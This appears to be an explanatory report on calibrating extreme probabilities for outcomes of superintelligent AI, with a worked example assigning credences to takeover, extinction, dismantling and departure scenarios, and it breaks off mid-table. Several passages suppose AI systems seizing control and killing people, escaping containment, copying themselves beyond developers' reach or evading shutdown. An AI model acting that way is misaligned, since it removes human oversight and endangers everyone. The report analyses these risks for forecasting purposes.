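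### Comparing outcomes with one another

Forecasters can also check a probability against those of the other outcomes on the list, and the survey suggests that people are better at this sort of comparison. Pinsent gives the example of a forecaster who puts extinction from all biological causes at 1% and extinction from natural pandemics at 0.8%. The forecaster should see that these figures attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and have the chance to correct them.

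Comparing outcomes of different severity is especially useful for checking a probability of extinction. The tournament asked about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 9% for such a catastrophe by 2100 and 1% for extinction, so if nearly all extinctions would begin with such a catastrophe, about one catastrophe in nine would go on to kill everyone. The experts' medians of 20% and 6% imply three in ten. Someone who gives 5% to a catastrophe of this size after ASI and one in a million to extinction by the same route is implying that only one such catastrophe in 50,000 would end in extinction. They may have a reason for this, but many people who write "one in a million" would be surprised by the implication.

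The comparison can also lower an estimate. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on that post, points out that the tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left, a loss of about 99.99994% of the population. Grilo suspects that many forecasters picture a disaster that kills 99% or 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors, and report its probability as the probability of extinction. Asking separately about 90%, 99%, 99.99% and so on makes the forecaster explain what kills the last few thousand people. An AI system that hunted down survivors might kill them, but a war or a famine might not.

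An outcome is at least as probable as any one way it could come about, so estimating the probability of a single route gives a lower limit. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to an ASI having goals that it could pursue much better away from Earth, and a 1% chance that an ASI with such goals would abandon the planet. Together, these estimates give the departure a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. A person who had written "one in a million" for it must either raise that figure at least a hundredfold or explain which of the two steps is so much less likely than 1%.

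### A reason for every factor of ten

Once a person has roughly placed an outcome on the ladder, they can ask which reasons moved them there from a more ordinary starting probability. Each factor of ten needs its own reason. Suppose someone starts with a 1 in 20 chance that the ASI departs, but feels that one in a million is about right. They list every consideration against that outcome and how much each one lowers the probability.

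| Consideration | Factor | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 in 20 |
| The computers, power stations and factories an ASI needs would be on Earth | 10 | About 1 in 190 |
| An ASI could send copies of itself into space and still keep a presence here | 10 | About 1 in 1,900 |

Their third consideration, that an ASI would have to build rockets before it could go anywhere, largely repeats the first, since rockets come from factories. Counting it in full would use the same reason twice. If they can think of nothing else, they should stop at about 1 in 2,000. Reaching one in a million would take a further factor of about 500, and their only reason for applying it is that the scenario still feels absurd.

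Independent checks can supply such factors quickly. Suppose someone checks whether a large number is prime using a computer program that is wrong one time in 1,000, a printed table that is wrong one time in 100, and a hand calculation that is wrong one time in ten. If the errors are independent and all three methods agree, very little doubt remains. Independent checks like these are rarely available for outcomes after ASI. Three arguments for why an ASI would stay on Earth may all assume that it wants resources, and if that assumption is false, all three fail.

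Specific details also provide factors, and these are much easier to defend. In the scenario that people find silliest, the ASI leaves within a week of its creation. A week is 1/520 of ten years, but an ASI that wanted to leave might hurry, before anyone could interfere, so the person might say that one departure in 50 would happen that early. The two considerations in the table lower the probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000, and specifying the first week lowers it to about 1 in 100,000. The entry on the list should be the broader outcome, at 1 in 2,000, unless the person has some reason to care about that week.

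The feeling of absurdity that remains may deserve a little weight, because people sometimes notice problems with a scenario before they can put them into words. But in the experiments on general knowledge, when people stated odds 10,000 times higher, their actual odds of being right were less than five times higher. On that evidence, an unexplained feeling might justify lowering an estimate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000, but it can't justify lowering it to one in a million.

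## Allowing for error in the argument itself

A good argument can justify a much smaller probability than a feeling of absurdity can, but the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is really the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To find the overall chance, a reader also has to consider the case in which it is not:

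P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | not sound) × P(not sound)

Here X is the catastrophe. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that X would have a probability of one in a thousand if it did. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. The second term supplies 99.99% of the total. The report could have said one in a trillion, or zero, and the answer would have been almost the same.

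The correction is large only for extreme probabilities. If the report had given 10%, the same values would have changed it to 9.9%. Most published figures for AI are in this ordinary range. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on public risk assessment, describes the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". The formula matters most to people who are nearly certain either that ASI will kill everyone or that it won't.

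Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in the report's argument is more likely to mean that its figure of one in a billion was too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. Doubt about the argument therefore raises the probability, while doubt about an argument for near-certainty lowers it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. In their example, the formula raises one in a billion to one in a million. Even with a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the result would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

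### How often careful work contains serious errors

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat, so the theory was at fault. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

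Such stories don't show how common errors are. Ord and colleagues collected most of the rates in the table. The retraction figure comes from *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026).

| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Research papers from 2021 that journals later retracted | 0.12% |
| Drug administrations in hospitals with a wrong dose | 1–2% |
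| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% |

These rates measure different things. Many spreadsheet errors are harmless, and most of the statistical mistakes came from rounding or copying, which seldom overturns a conclusion. The retraction rate is closer to the quantity used in the formula, but journals retract only papers whose faults somebody has noticed, so Ord and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. They also believed that honest mistakes caused most retractions, whereas Venturini and colleagues cite estimates that misconduct causes most retractions in biomedicine. For a technical argument that experts have checked, a chance of serious error between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 seems reasonable, but this range is a guess.

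Risk estimates can be very unreliable. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that research on modified flu viruses causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

Arguments about ASI have even less support. In the literature that Beard and colleagues reviewed, every source on the threat from AI relied at least partly on someone's opinion. No experiment has tested how an ASI behaves, and key terms such as "goal" and "control" are vaguer than the terms in a physics paper. A 10% chance that such an argument is seriously flawed is a modest estimate.

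### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on the safety reports for two particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered with the cosmic ray argument, which is that particles from space have been colliding at similar or higher energies for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An influential analysis based on this argument put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

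The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to discuss them would be on a planet that had escaped them. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

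Critics of the Large Hadron Collider feared it might create dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano found no significant risk and published no probability. In a talk at Oxford, however, Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No argument is reliable enough to support that number as an overall probability. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the overall probability would be about 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

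Ord and colleagues worked out how small the unknown values would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires the chance of disaster to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider started.

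That further argument doesn't seem hard to find. Even if the safety report was wrong, there would be a disaster only if the collider produced black holes, which only speculative theories predict, and the report's mistake had hidden a real danger from them. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence about who was right, because a risk of 0.15% would also have led to no disaster about 998 times in 1,000.

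### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander distinguishes between the confidence inside an argument and the confidence outside it. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, that is the confidence inside the model. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should have a lower confidence outside it, because programmers make mistakes and staff sometimes attach a number to the wrong candidate. If the model is worthless, that person should return to their original estimate, perhaps 50%.

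If an argument has a 10% chance of failing, and its failure would leave a person with the credence they had before hearing it, the argument can lower that credence by at most a factor of ten. If it has a 1% chance of failing, the limit is a factor of 100. These limits hold however low a probability the argument assigns to the outcome.

Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist argument that a creator must have made living cells, because the odds against one forming by chance are 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may well be correct, but the argument treats the random assembly of a whole cell as the only alternative to a creator. Cells could have developed gradually from something simpler, and the calculation doesn't give the probability of that.

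### The claim that ASI almost surely kills everyone

Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99%, reported by Scribner, is a good test of the formula at the high end. Suppose someone has an argument that makes extinction 99.99% likely given ASI. The table shows the overall probability they should assign to extinction given ASI, depending on how likely the argument is to fail and how likely extinction would be if it did.

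| Extinction if the argument fails | 10% chance of failure | 30% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 71.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 85% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% |

The best reply from this side is that the bottom row is right. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a partial defence of confident predictions of doom, compares ASI to a program being run for the first time. Such a program usually crashes, and if the programmer is wrong about why it will crash, it usually crashes for another reason. Similarly, when a company's head of security believes that its systems are insecure, the possibility that they are wrong is little comfort, because a security chief who misunderstands the system is a further problem. On this view, most surprises are bad. The essay sketches a case in which a 99% chance of doom falls to 90%, and attributes the difference to specific kinds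 of good luck, such as regulation that gives safety research ten more years.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats uncertainty itself as a reason for optimism. Whether it succeeds depends on which part of the argument fails. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists three questions it thinks the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. If the argument is wrong only about what the first superintelligence looks like, extinction might still be 90% likely. If it is wrong because alignment turns out to be easy, extinction becomes far less likely. As a commenter on the essay objected, the point in dispute is whether the comparison with failed first attempts holds.

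Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim complete certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their book's website, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* answers a blogger who had called the book overconfident. It points out that the book makes a claim about the world, that everyone would die, and does not argue that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. This describes the book fairly, but a reader who wants a probability still has to allow for the chance that the book's argument is wrong.

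### The claim that ASI almost surely cannot

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view. He could have no concerns and still assign extinction a probability above zero, and his comparison with nuclear holocaust suggests that he does. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) makes a narrower claim, that nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030. Someone could agree with Marcus because they expect superintelligence to arrive later.

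Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that a superintelligence would have to experiment in the world to predict it, and that markets, societies and ecosystems, which also process information, would react to what it does and so constrain it. Suppose someone concludes that, if this argument is sound, the probability of extinction is one in a million. If the argument has a 10% chance of failing, and extinction would then be 5% likely, the overall probability is about 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

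A defender's best reply is to dispute the 5%. Even if markets and societies can't restrain an ASI, it would cause extinction only if it also had a reason to kill people and the persistence to find the last few thousand. The probability of extinction from an unrestrained ASI might therefore be only 1 in 10,000, which would bring the total down to about 1 in 90,000.

This is a legitimate move, but the 1 in 10,000 now needs its own defence. That defence can't assume that society would restrain the ASI, because we have just supposed that it wouldn't. To keep the total near one in a million, the defender would have to put the probability of extinction below about 1 in 100,000 even if nothing restrains the ASI. Few arguments about the motives of a system that nobody has built could support a probability that low.

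### A floor under every absurd scenario

The most common objection to the formula is that it seems to prove too much. Any argument might be flawed, including the arguments against scenarios that nobody takes seriously. Suppose someone predicts that an ASI will carve the Moon into a statue of Napoleon. If the argument against this has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the statue has a 1 in 1,000 chance if the argument is flawed, then the statue's probability is 1 in 100,000. The same reasoning seems to apply to statues of Cleopatra, Mozart and everyone else.

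The Moon can become at most one statue, so a million different statues can't each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, which would total 1,000%. A statue of Napoleon gets that probability if the argument against it has a 1% chance of failing and the statue is given a one in a thousand chance when it does. One in a thousand is too high, because a flaw in the argument gives no reason to prefer Napoleon to a million other people. Even if carving the Moon into a statue had a 1% chance once the argument failed, the chance of a Napoleon statue would then be about 1 in 100 million, and its overall probability would be about 1 in 10 billion.

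Lotteries work the same way. Someone who gives Bob's ticket a one-in-a-billion chance may be wrong about how the lottery works, and it may even be rigged, but they have no reason to think that anyone rigged it for Bob. Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry about dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't destroy the world. Without any plausible way for the pencil to do so, not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. (Whether a tiny probability of an enormous loss should affect decisions is a separate problem, known as Pascal's mugging.)

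So the formula sets no fixed minimum probability for any scenario, though a broad outcome such as "an AI system takes control" shares the probability with few alternatives.

To estimate P(X | not sound), a person can imagine that an expert they trust has found a fatal flaw in the argument but hasn't said where. They then list every outcome the argument had excluded and reassign the probabilities. For example, the argument that an ASI will have no goals of its own counts against an AI takeover, an ASI that leaves Earth, an ASI that adopts a religion and the statue of Napoleon. If the argument fails, takeover might get 20%, leaving Earth 0.5% and the statue still almost nothing. A 10% chance of failure therefore adds 2 percentage points to the probability of takeover and 1 in 2,000 to that of leaving Earth.

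Sometimes the kind of flaw an argument is likely to have should change these figures. The physicists at Castle Bravo had left out a source of energy, so their error could only make the bomb more powerful. Similarly, suppose someone argues that an ASI can't escape because its developers have thought of every route. If that argument fails, the developers probably missed a route, so escape is more likely than it seemed before anyone made the argument.

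### When several arguments justify a smaller number

One argument with a 10% chance of failing can lower a credence only tenfold, but three might lower it a thousandfold if they fail independently. Giddings and Mangano defended the safety of the Large Hadron Collider with a series of arguments, each covering the case in which the earlier ones were wrong. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar charged ones made by cosmic rays, evidently without harm. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

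The benefit of having several arguments disappears quickly if they share an assumption. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of the ASI leaving Earth, then finds several arguments that would each practically rule it out if sound. Each argument has a 10% chance of failing, and if they all fail, the person goes back to 1 in 2,000.

| Arguments against the departure | Chance that all fail | New credence |
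|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three, failing independently | 0.1% | 1 in 2 million |
| Three, with a shared assumption that has a 2% chance of being false | About 2% | About 1 in 100,000 |

In the last row, adding ten more arguments with the same assumption would hardly change the answer. Beard and colleagues note that fault trees handle such shared causes of failure poorly, and that Bayesian networks, which diagram how each part of a system depends on others, handle them better.

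A person can test whether two arguments are independent by imagining that the first has been refuted and asking whether they would then trust the second less. Arguments from different fields, made by people who don't want the same conclusion, are more likely to pass. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to attack the assessment. They also suggest checking whether the same theory correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. For ASI, a theory that predicts advanced systems will never resist their operators should at least be right about the systems people already use.

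## A complete worked example

Suppose Ruth wants to divide her credence among the possible outcomes of ASI. She assumes that ASI exists by 2040 and judges the outcome as of 2060. Her numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast, so readers can substitute their own. In her first draft, she assigns probabilities to the outcomes she finds believable and dismisses two others.

| Entry | The world in 2060 | First draft |
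|---|---|---|
| A | ASI is in use under broad human control | 50% |
| B | A small group holds control, and no rival has a realistic way to remove it | 15% |
| C | AI systems govern, and most people are alive | 12% |
| D | AI systems have taken control, and nearly everyone is dead | 15% |
| E | Nearly everyone has died in a human war fought with ASI | 5% |
| F | People have dismantled ASI, and nobody has a realistic way to rebuild it | "Implausible", 0 |
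| H | The AI systems have left Earth and leave people alone | "Absurd", 0 |
| G | None of these | 3% |

Ruth tests the wording on scenarios from *60+ Possible Futures*. In "Zoo-keeper AI", an AI keeps a number of humans alive and otherwise goes about its business. If the number is small, the scenario belongs under D. In "Multipolar Cohabitation", humans, robots and virtual humans live together and no single agent can overpower the rest. This scenario fits none of her named entries, so it goes under G.

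### Step 1: a number for "implausible"

F happens only if people seriously attempt to dismantle ASI and succeed. Ruth puts the probability of a serious attempt at 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would limit research and control chip exports, concedes that the political will for the full agreement does not exist today. It also aims to stop ASI from being built too early, whereas F requires governments to give up a system they already have. But a disaster could change their minds quickly.

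If people try, she gives them a 20% chance of success. Powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so no single button turns them off. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. Her probability for F is therefore 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%.

The 20% is an average over two kinds of attempt. Ruth thinks half would follow a disaster, when the ASI might resist, and gives those a 10% chance of success. The other half would come while the ASI still obeys, and she gives those 30%. The total is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.02, which is again 2%. If she had considered only attempts after a disaster, she would have estimated 1%.

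In "Disappearing Pivotal Act AI", another scenario on the same list, an AI makes further AGI impossible and then destroys itself. This needs no human attempt, so the 2% doesn't cover it. In Ruth's wording, *people* have dismantled ASI, so this scenario goes under G.

### Step 2: a number for "absurd"

When pressed about H, Ruth says one in a million, and she has an argument for it. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that an ASI would start on Earth, where it could use the oceans as coolant and turn matter into space probes. Sparing the planet would slow it down. Even an ASI that built its machines elsewhere would probably want the Sun's light, and unless it made the effort to let some through, too little would reach Earth to keep plants growing.

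Some people expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

Ruth trusts her argument at 95%. If it fails, she gives H 0.2%. Allowing for error in the argument, she gets

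0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so trusting the argument at 90% would have doubled the result.

A figure for H as small as 0.2% is defensible for the case where her argument fails. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives some reasons to doubt the argument. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to keep them alive might be enough. But an AI that spares people can still stay and govern them, which is C, so most of the credence that her argument withheld from "Earth survives" would go to C.

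### Step 3: getting back to 100%

Ruth's eight entries now add up to 102.01%, and it would be easy to leave them that way. *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017) cites experiments by Van Wallendael and Hastie in which people who learned something about one hypothesis tended to revise only that one, so their probabilities no longer added up to 100%.

F and H total 2.01%, which leaves 97.99% for the other six. Those six currently add up to 100%, so Ruth multiplies each by 0.9799.

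| Entry | First draft | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: broad human control | 50% | 50% | 50% | 49.0% |
| B: small group | 15% | 15% | 15% | 14.7% |
| C: AI governs, people live | 12% | 12% | 12% | 11.8% |
| D: AI takes control, nearly all die | 15% | 15% | 15% | 14.7% |
| E: human war | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4.9% |
| F: dismantled | 0 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| H: AI leaves | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
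| G: none of these | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Total | 100% | 102% | 102.01% | 100% |

Dividing all eight entries by 1.0201 would also bring the total back to 100%, but it would lower F to 1.96%, and she had just worked out that F should be 2%.

Ruth shrinks all six entries because her first draft gave F and H 0%, though both were already on her list, and divided their share among the other six, making each slightly too high. Multiplying by a common factor keeps the ratios between the six the same, and she has learned nothing that would change them. If she thought that a world able to dismantle ASI would otherwise have been a world with broad human control, she could reasonably take the whole 2% from A instead.

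The calculation would be different if F and H had never been on the list, because Ruth's 3% for "none of these" would already have covered them. Naming them would only divide G into 2% for F, 0.01% for H and 0.99% for whatever remains. A to E would keep their first-draft figures, since nothing about them was wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, call this "shaving off" a new hypothesis from the catch-all. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, also defends catch-alls, and treats noticing a new possibility as learning to distinguish things one had previously lumped together.

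The philosopher John Earman worried that shaving leaves less and less for each later hypothesis. Ruth would meet this problem at once, because after she took the probabilities of F and H out of her catch-all, at most 0.99% would remain for the next hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by writing the catch-all's probability as an unknown, τ, and multiplying every named entry by 1 − τ. Ruth's 50% for A would then mean half of the probability outside G. She would not have to claim to know G's probability, but she would no longer have a number for A.

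### Step 4: splitting D

Ruth now divides D into three routes, taken from Redwood Research's notes. AI systems might kill people to seize or keep power. They might kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans. Or they might actively want people dead, or changed so drastically that it amounts to death. She estimates the probability of each route separately, without looking at her earlier figure.

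| Route to D | Judged alone | Overlap removed | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to seize or keep power | 7% | 7% | 6.6% |
| By-product of expansion | 8% | 7% | 6.6% |
| Wanting people dead | 3% | 3% | 2.8% |
| D as a whole | 18% | 17% | 16.0% |

The parts come to 18%, although D stood at 14.7%. One point is double counting. Ruth had imagined takeovers that kill most people and an expansion that finishes off the survivors, and had put these under both routes. She leaves them under the takeover. (Redwood Research prevents this overlap by estimating deaths from the takeover only for cases in which expansion has not already caused extinction.)

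Some of the remaining rise may be real, because Ruth was thinking only of AI systems that attack people on purpose when she wrote her first draft, and deaths as a by-product hadn't occurred to her. The rest is probably the usual effect of unpacking. To estimate that effect, she splits C just as finely, into AI systems that rule openly, that rule in secret, and that look after people without giving them any say. She thinks of no new way for C to happen, but its total still rises from 11.8% to 12.6%, a relative increase of about 7%. She therefore divides D's 17% by 1.07, which gives 16%, and leaves C at its old figure. One comparison gives only a crude estimate, but using it is better than picking whichever total she prefers.

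The whole rise in D could be legitimate, but only for someone whose numbers came from equal shares. In Pettigrew (2022), *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, someone knows nothing about a friend's politics and gives a third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. They then learn that there are two sorts of liberal. Pettigrew thinks they may reasonably switch to a quarter for each of the four positions, which raises "liberal" from a third to a half, because they would have started that way had they known. The same reasoning would raise D from one share in eight to three shares in ten. Ruth had reasons for giving A 50% and E 5%, so the number of lines under D shouldn't matter much to her.

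To offset D's extra 1.3 points, Ruth this time scales every other entry by 84/85.3, or about 0.985. F falls to 1.97% and H stays at about 1 in 10,000.

### Telling someone else

Ruth's calculator now shows A at 48.247%. Lewis recommends stating a best number and how much it would change with more thought. He would not want her to report every digit, just as a doctor whose treatment worked for one patient in seven should not report 14.285% without comment. But he would not want 16% rounded to 15% either, because 16% can accurately express the view of someone who wavers between 15% and 20% but leans towards 15%.

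| Entry | Number | What Ruth adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | "A week of reading would probably move this by 10 points." |
| B | 14% | "A week would move it by about 5 points." |
| C | 12% | "I'm surer of C and D together, at 28%, than of how they divide." |
| D | 16% | "I said 15% before I looked at the separate routes." |
| E | 5% | "A good forecaster could be anywhere from 1% to 12%." |
| F | 2% | "That's 10% for a serious attempt and 20% for its success." |
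| H | 1 in 10,000 | "It would be 1 in 500 if my argument failed." |
| G | 3% | "I haven't worked on this one." |

She also has to repeat the condition each time, because a listener who misses the "if" will think her more worried than she is.

The large entries have hardly changed since the first draft, and G is now the weakest number. Its 3% is low for a list made up mostly of stories, where 10% to 30% is easier to defend. The example keeps G at 3% for simplicity, but Ruth would do better to raise it before quoting the list to anyone. Raising it to 10% would shrink each of the other entries by about 7% of its value, taking A to 45% and D to 15%.

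### Which numbers one new fact would move

Suppose Ruth learns that an AI system has copied itself beyond its developers' reach, and thinks this is five times as probable in worlds that end in C, D or H as in the others. She multiplies the probabilities of those three outcomes by five, then rescales the whole list to total 100%. A falls from 48% to 23%, C rises from 12% to 28%, and D rises from 16% to 38%. This fact would change the list by more percentage points than any other single fact considered here.

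Of the named entries, H could change by the largest factor. Finding a fatal flaw in the argument that an ASI would want Earth would make H twenty times as likely, though that would take only a fifth of a percentage point from the rest of the list. F depends almost as directly on one number. If engineers managed to shut down a powerful system that was trying to evade them, Ruth might raise the chance of success from 20% to 60%, and F would triple to about 6%. The same test should also make her less worried about C and D, so she would have to revise those too.

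Evidence about what AI systems care about would mostly move credence between C and D. Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction at around 25% if misaligned AI systems take over. Applying that to the 28% Ruth gives C and D together would cut D to 7% and raise C to 21%. The match is loose because Redwood Research counts only the death of every person, allows 300 years for it, and leaves out AI systems that gained power by trading fairly with people. One reader of the notes put the chance that AI systems would care about people even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Someone who agreed would move most of the 28% to D instead.

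G's probability would jump if something happened that every named entry made very improbable. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which had a chance of 1 in 10 billion in a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 in a careless one. She then realises that the test strips may be contaminated and always give a positive result. If she had given that possibility 1% beforehand and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen, its probability would now be 98%. Ruth can't do this calculation for G until she has thought of a specific new outcome. But if the news in 2045 is as improbable under A to F and H as five positive tests are in a careful kitchen, she should start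 looking for such an outcome and expect to give it far more than 3%.

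## Testing calibration when the main outcomes cannot be scored

If ASI exists by 2040, Ruth will learn in 2060 which of her eight entries came true, but that single result can hardly test a probability as small as the 1 in 10,000 she gave to an ASI leaving Earth. To test a small probability directly, a forecaster needs many similar cases. The rule of three, a shortcut from medical statistics, gives the number needed.

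If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without the event, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/*n*. For example, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none of them has a seizure, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 500. Drug-safety staff use this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

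| Claim to support | Cases needed, with no event in any of them |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 60 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below one in a million | 3 million |

Nobody has three million comparable forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, where the forecasts generally matched how often events happened. Even if all of them had been one-in-a-million forecasts and none had come true, the upper limit on the true rate would still be three in a million. The cases also have to be independent, and questions about AI seldom are, because a training method that works better than anyone expected can make a hundred forecasts wrong at once.

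Ruling out a much larger probability is easier. If each event in some class had a 1% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance that none happened in 300 cases. Seeing none in 300 cases therefore favours one in a million over 1% by about 20 to one. Equally strong evidence for one in a million over one in 100,000 would take more than 330,000 cases without an event.

### Two scoring rules at the extremes

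The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and result. Its main alternative, the logarithmic score (log score), is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The table compares a forecaster who gives an event 1% with one who gives it one in a million.

| Score | Said 1% | Said one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.98 | 1.00 |
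| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.000000000001 |
| Log, event happens | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Log, event doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

When the event happens, the Brier score hardly separates the two people, although the second gave it a probability ten thousand times lower than the first did. The log score gives the second person three times the first person's penalty, a difference of 9.2 points. The second person gains only 0.01 points on each question where the event doesn't happen, so making up that difference takes about 900 such questions. With the Brier score, it takes about 200.

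The two scores can therefore rank the same people in opposite orders. If such events happen once in 300 cases, the one-in-a-million forecaster will, on average, have the better Brier score and the worse log score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show more generally that for any event less likely than not, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. This is because the Brier score depends on absolute distance, and zero is closer to 0.33% than 1% is, while the log score depends on ratios.

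Jewson (2018) argues in *The problem with the Brier score* that meteorologists should abandon the score because of how it ranks forecasts of rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 times, a forecast of 1 in 400 seems a fair attempt and a forecast of zero a failure, yet zero gets the better Brier score on average. This example compares two wrong forecasts. It doesn't show that the Brier score encourages anyone to lie, because the score is proper, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating their real credence.

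The drawback of the log score is that its penalties have no upper limit. One or two surprises can decide a whole contest, and giving zero probability to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty. Serafini and colleagues would choose between the scores according to the task. The log score is the better choice for a list of outcomes after ASI, where the difference between 1% and one in a million matters.

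Neither score makes up for a lack of cases. Seismologists divide a region into cells a tenth of a degree across and forecast each cell separately, so even a quiet period gives them many results. They can also calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores and decline to rank them if it includes zero. The world after ASI can't be divided into cells and observed many times, but forecasters can score themselves on related questions.

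### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The largest set of such questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest whose extinction forecasts appear earlier in this report. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants had given to results AI later achieved.

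| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
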